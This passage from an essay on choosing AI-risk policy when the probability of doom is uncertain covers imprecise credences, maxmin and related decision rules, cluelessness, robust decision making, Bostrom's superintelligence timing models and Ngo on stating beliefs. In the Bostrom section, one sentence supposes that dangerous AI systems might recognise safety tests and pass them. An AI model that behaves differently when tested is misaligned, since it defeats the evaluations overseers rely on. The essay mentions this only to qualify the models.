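100 × 0.1 × P(doom) = 10 × P(doom)

The measure is worth buying when P(doom) is above 0.1 if it costs 1 unit, or above 0.01 if it costs 0.1 units.

| P(doom) | Expected saving | Net gain if it costs 1 | Net gain if it costs 0.1 |
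|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 0.14 | −0.86 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.314 | 3.14 | 2.14 | 3.04 |

If the measure costs 1, the forecaster can't say whether the government should buy it, because the break-even probability of 0.1 lies inside her range. If it costs 0.1, the government should buy it, and she doesn't need a single probability to say so. Someone who rejects the measure at that price because P(doom) is unknowable is acting as though P(doom) were below 0.01, which her inputs rule out.

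The example assumes that the measure removes a tenth of the risk wherever the risk comes from. If it reduces only the risk after a Singularity, which has a probability of 0.3, the expected saving is 3 × P(D | S). The cheap measure is then worth buying only if P(D | S) is above about 0.033, and a forecaster who knows nothing about the aftermath can't tell whether it is. If the measure reduces only the risk of catastrophes that happen without a Singularity, the expected saving is 0.14 units whatever P(D | S) is, so the measure is worth its cost of 0.1. A measure that might make the aftermath more dangerous could be a bad idea even if it were free. People can therefore make some decisions without a precise P(doom), but they still need to know roughly what their actions would do.

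### Beliefs without a single number

Some philosophers think the forecaster should keep the whole range as her state of belief. This state, called an imprecise credence, is a set of probability functions instead of one. The set is like a committee whose members each have ordinary, coherent credences. One member thinks P(D | S) is 0, another thinks it is 1, and there is a member for every value in between. The forecaster believes whatever they all agree on. When evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' theorem.

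In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines asking a friend for the chance of rain tomorrow and getting the answer 0.50496847, which sounds silly. Clifton thinks that anyone who agrees has already accepted imprecision in principle, so the only question left is how much there should be. A precise Bayesian could reply that the friend has an exact credence but can't detect it to eight digits, just as a person has an exact height that a tape measure can't show.

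DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, defends a view that is harder to dismiss as rounding. A person asked whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or equally likely may sometimes answer "none of the above", which is different from thinking them equally likely. Suppose the forecaster can't say whether doom after a Singularity is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with 30 red balls out of 100. If she thought the two were equally likely, changing one more ball to red would make her favour the urn. If she still can't say which is more likely after that change, her belief is indeterminate.

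People with imprecise credences need a rule for making decisions, because the members of the committee may recommend different options. Under maxmin expected utility, a person chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the members is highest. For the measure that costs 1, the lowest values come from the member who puts P(doom) at 0.314. That member expects a loss of 31.4 without the measure and 28.26 + 1 = 29.26 with it, so the government should buy it.

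A more permissive rule allows any option that is best according to at least one member. Under this rule, buying the measure and not buying it are both acceptable at a cost of 1, but only buying is acceptable at 0.1. The maximality rule is even more permissive, forbidding an option only if some other option is better according to every member.

The two permissive rules can differ when there are three options. Suppose the government could also buy a half-measure that removes a twentieth of the risk for 0.6 units. The half-measure is never the best option, because doing nothing is better when P(doom) is below 0.12 and the full measure is better when P(doom) is above 0.08. But neither alternative beats it across the whole range, so maximality allows the half-measure and the other rule doesn't.

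The aftermath of a Singularity matters under all of these rules. If we know nothing about P(D | S), so that it could be anything up to 1, the worst case for building superhuman AI is certain doom. Maxmin then forbids building it, whatever the possible benefits, unless the worst case for not building it is just as bad. The permissive rules probably allow either choice.

### Objections to imprecise credences

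New evidence can widen the range, even in very simple cases. Suppose a woman has no idea whether a certain river is longer than 500 kilometres, and her credence that it is runs from 0.1 to 0.9. A friend looks up the answer and takes a fair coin whose faces she can't tell apart. He writes the true answer, "yes" or "no", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. Before he tosses the coin, her credence in heads is exactly 0.5. It lands with "yes" facing up, which means it landed heads if the river is longer than 500 kilometres and tails if it isn't. Her credence in heads therefore now also runs from 0.1 to 0.9.

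The same thing would have happened if "no" had come up, so she knew beforehand that looking at the coin would make her credence in heads imprecise. Under maxmin she might even pay not to look, if she had a good bet on heads and could cancel it afterwards. Defenders reply that she has learned something from the coin. Whether it landed heads now depends on the answer to a question about which she knows very little, so her credence in heads should be just as imprecise as her credence in that answer. This is a reasonable account of her beliefs, but paying to avoid free information is still strange.

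Indecision is a more practical problem. If the rule permits a government either to buy a measure or not to, it hasn't helped the government choose. A defender can say that the evidence doesn't settle the matter and that people should then decide on other grounds, such as fairness or what voters want. Most short-term decisions are the same for every probability in the range, as with the cheap measure, so imprecision doesn't paralyse everyday life.

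Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that imprecise credences allow choices that no perfectly rational person would make. Suppose someone's credence in a claim runs from 0.05 to 0.7, and she knows she will be offered two bets in a row.

| Bet | If the claim is true | If it is false | Expected value across her range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | loses $10 | wins $15 | −$2.50 to $13.75 |
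| B | wins $15 | loses $10 | −$8.75 to $7.50 |
| Both | wins $5 | wins $5 | $5 |

Each bet looks bad to some members of her committee. The permissive rules let her refuse both, and maxmin requires her to if she considers them one at a time. If she refuses both, she misses a certain gain of $5. Anyone with a single credence would accept at least one of them, because A is worth taking at any credence below 0.6 and B at any credence above 0.4.

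She could instead compare whole plans before the first offer. Taking both bets is better than taking neither at every probability in her range, so all the rules forbid refusing both. But once she has refused A, she faces the same bet B as someone who was never offered A, and it is hard to see why her refusal should oblige her to accept it. Governments can make a similar mistake with safety measures. If one measure helps only when developers are careless and another only when training produces bad goals, a government could reject each as unproven even though the two together would be worth adopting on every view.

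### Soares on caution

Nate Soares argues against maxmin in *Knightian uncertainty*. He thinks people like the rule because it sounds cautious, and he uses a game to show that it isn't. In the game, a player faces one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must choose drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,300 (average $3) | win $2 |
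| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,500 (average $5) | win $10 |

Under maxmin, a player who has no credence about the boxes compares $3 with $2 and chooses drawer A, so she loses $1,000 in 99 games out of 100. She guards against the worse box but accepts a large gamble inside it. A Bayesian who cared only about the average would choose drawer B if she gave Box 2 a probability above 1/6.

Soares thinks people should account for caution in the values they give to outcomes. He would choose a certain $100 over a gamble that pays $101 unless a thousand-sided die shows a 1, in which case he pays $898. The gamble is worth a tenth of a cent more on average, but losing $898 would hurt him more than the extra dollar would help. If the dollar amounts already included everything he cared about, he would take the gamble.

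His other example is a tennis match that has already finished. Someone who thinks her credence that Anabel won should be either 0 or 1, but doesn't know which, would use the whole range from 0 to 1. Under maxmin she would refuse a bet on either player even at odds of a billion to one in her favour. Defenders can answer that a sensible range wouldn't reach 0 and 1. If it went from 0.001 to 0.999, she would accept either bet. A forecaster who says P(D | S) could be anything from 0 to 1 can't give that answer.

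Soares accepts much of what people mean by Knightian uncertainty. He agrees that people should expect surprises, widen their error bars and often wait for more information. He also thinks maxmin can be a useful rule of thumb, since people are overconfident and an extra unit of most goods is worth less to someone who already has more of them. But he would treat all uncertainty as ordinary uncertainty, and he points out that refusing to act is also a bet. A forecaster who agrees with him still needs reasons to choose 0.05 over 0.7 for P(D | S).

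### When long-run effects can't be compared

DiGiovanni's view could undermine much more than P(doom). Suppose someone is considering a donation to AI safety research. The donation might lower P(doom) by making systems safer, or raise it by making powerful systems reliable enough to sell sooner. If the members of her committee disagree about which effect is larger, donating is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as keeping the money. DiGiovanni concludes that people might be clueless about how their decisions affect the long-term future.

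In *Maximal Cluelessness*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen raises the problem for effective altruists, who try to rank causes by how much good each one does. Many of these rankings are in doubt under the maximality rule because the indirect effects of any action are hugely important and very hard to work out. Someone could still rank causes by their near-term effects, but would need a reason to ignore the long-term ones.

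*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* replies that these arguments confuse how a person should choose a credence with which credence the evidence supports. The second question may have an exact answer even if nobody can describe a reliable way to find it, and the same may be true of philosophical questions. The distinction is sound, but a number that nobody can find won't help a government choose. At most, the distinction encourages people to make their best guess and treat it as possibly wrong.

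### Policies that work across models

Planners in other fields have a practical method for problems like this, called robust decision making. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed it for cases of deep uncertainty, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Planners run a proposed policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the policy to deal with those failures and run it again. They aim for a policy that does reasonably well in most of the futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

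RAND researchers used the method with a water agency in Southern California. They found that the agency's plan was most likely to fail if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced the water the agency could import, and less rain soaked into the ground. Nobody had to estimate how likely this combination was. The agency could watch for it and decide in advance what to do if it began to happen.

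Planners often calculate regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would. For the measure that costs 1 unit, the greatest regret from buying it is 0.86, which occurs if P(doom) is 0.014. The greatest regret from not buying it is 2.14, which occurs if P(doom) is 0.314. Someone who wants to keep the greatest regret as small as possible would therefore buy it, without having to decide which P(doom) is right.

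But the method works much better without probabilities than without models, because its simulations need rules for how a policy changes each future. Hydrologists have such rules for water. Planners would have to invent them for the world after a Singularity, and their list of futures might leave out the one that matters.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think P(doom) estimates are too unreliable for policy, also say governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. In their 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology, they recommend making society more resilient, for example with better defences against cyberattacks. They reject restrictions on AI development because these would do harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

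Defences of this kind are a good first choice because people who disagree about P(doom) can all support them. But if a policy must help even when the risk is negligible, the lowest estimate is enough to rule it out. The cheap measure in the example is worth buying at every P(doom) from 0.014 to 0.314, yet this requirement would exclude it unless it had some other benefit. Requiring a policy to be good enough if the risk is high would also exclude relying on resilience alone, if a superhuman system could get past every defence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and have time to adapt, which is a forecast about a period that is unknowable according to the model-failure argument.

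### Bostrom's timing models

Another way to avoid choosing a P(doom) is to work out the best decision for each value. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) does this for risks from 1 to 99 per cent. It compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery, because the alternative isn't safe either. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will eventually die.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Where x is the probability that it goes badly, building it now rather than never raises life expectancy if

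(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true when x is below about 97 per cent. This is a result about average lifespan and doesn't show that a 97 per cent risk would be acceptable. It also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

People could also wait for safety research to lower the risk. The table gives the best waiting time for several combinations of starting risk and rate of safety progress, taken from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

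| Fall in risk per year | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | none | none | none | none | never launch |
| 10% | none | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | none | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | none | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

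In the second row, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but one person in 40 would die during that year. Most of them would have survived a launch, so the loss from waiting is about equal to the gain from the research.

The starting risk in the model is the chance of doom if people launch a superintelligence, which is close to P(D | S). If risk halves every year, the best wait changes by only about two years as the starting risk goes from 20 to 99 per cent. Finding out how fast safety research is progressing may therefore be more useful than a better estimate of the starting risk. If risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the starting risk matters much more. For a forecaster who thinks it could be anything from 0 to 1, the best wait could be anything from none to 16 years. If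 she narrows the range to between 0.05 and 0.7, the longest wait is still more than 12 years.

In a later model, the decision-maker doesn't know the risk and gives equal credence to seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, which average 50 per cent. A system fails a safety test with a probability equal to its true risk, so dangerous systems usually fail. One pass would lower the average risk from 50 to about 20 per cent. Bostrom concludes that people should choose a policy that responds to test results rather than choose a fixed date. That is good advice if dangerous systems can't recognise the tests. However, the seven equally likely values again rely on the principle of indifference.

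Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work. Counting the people who would otherwise have been born would make extinction a much greater loss, so it would probably favour longer waits. The AI risk researcher Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. For example, it might move development to less careful countries, or let hardware improve so much that progress is explosive when the pause ends. A government that assumed a pause was certain to lower the risk would be overlooking these possibilities.

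### Stating beliefs to people who expect surprises

Two people who would make the same decision may misunderstand each other because they report their beliefs differently. Richard Ngo describes two conventions in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*. Under "inside view" norms, people report what their model of the world implies. Under "Knightian" norms, they first adjust for gaps and mistakes in the model that they can't identify. For example, an expert in 1823 who tried to name the fastest-moving science of 2023 would probably never have thought of computer science, so an honest answer had to allow for a science that nobody could yet describe.

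If one person reports a P(doom) of 90 per cent under the first convention, a listener who follows the second hears a claim to foresee the future with astonishing accuracy. The two then argue about whether anyone can predict that well instead of about AI. Ngo writes that this kept happening in his debate with Yudkowsky. He advises people to make claims about their models where they can, such as that they see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive, and to word claims about the world so that they would still be accurate if the speaker allowed for more surprises or fewer. If they give a number, they should say whether it includes an allowance for unknown gaps in the model.

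According to Ngo, people can estimate the size of that allowance by asking how long they have studied a subject and how many of their predictions have come true. One reader pointed out that the allowance doesn't necessarily lower P(doom), because a person whose model fails falls back on her prior, which may be worrying too.

Suppose someone's model gives doom a probability of 0.9, and she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the model is sound. If f is the chance of doom when it isn't, then

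P(doom) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × f

Her P(doom) is about 0.54 if f is 0.01 and 0.74 if f is 0.5. Even if she has no idea what f is, her P(doom) lies between 0.54 and 0.94. She should buy the measure that costs 1 unit, since it is worth buying whenever P(doom) is above 0.1. This supports Ngo's view that an allowance for surprises often makes little difference to what people should do.

But it can matter a lot to someone who starts with a low estimate. If her model gives doom a probability of 0.05 and she trusts it just as much, her P(doom) could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.43. Whether she should buy the measure then depends on what she expects if her model is wrong.
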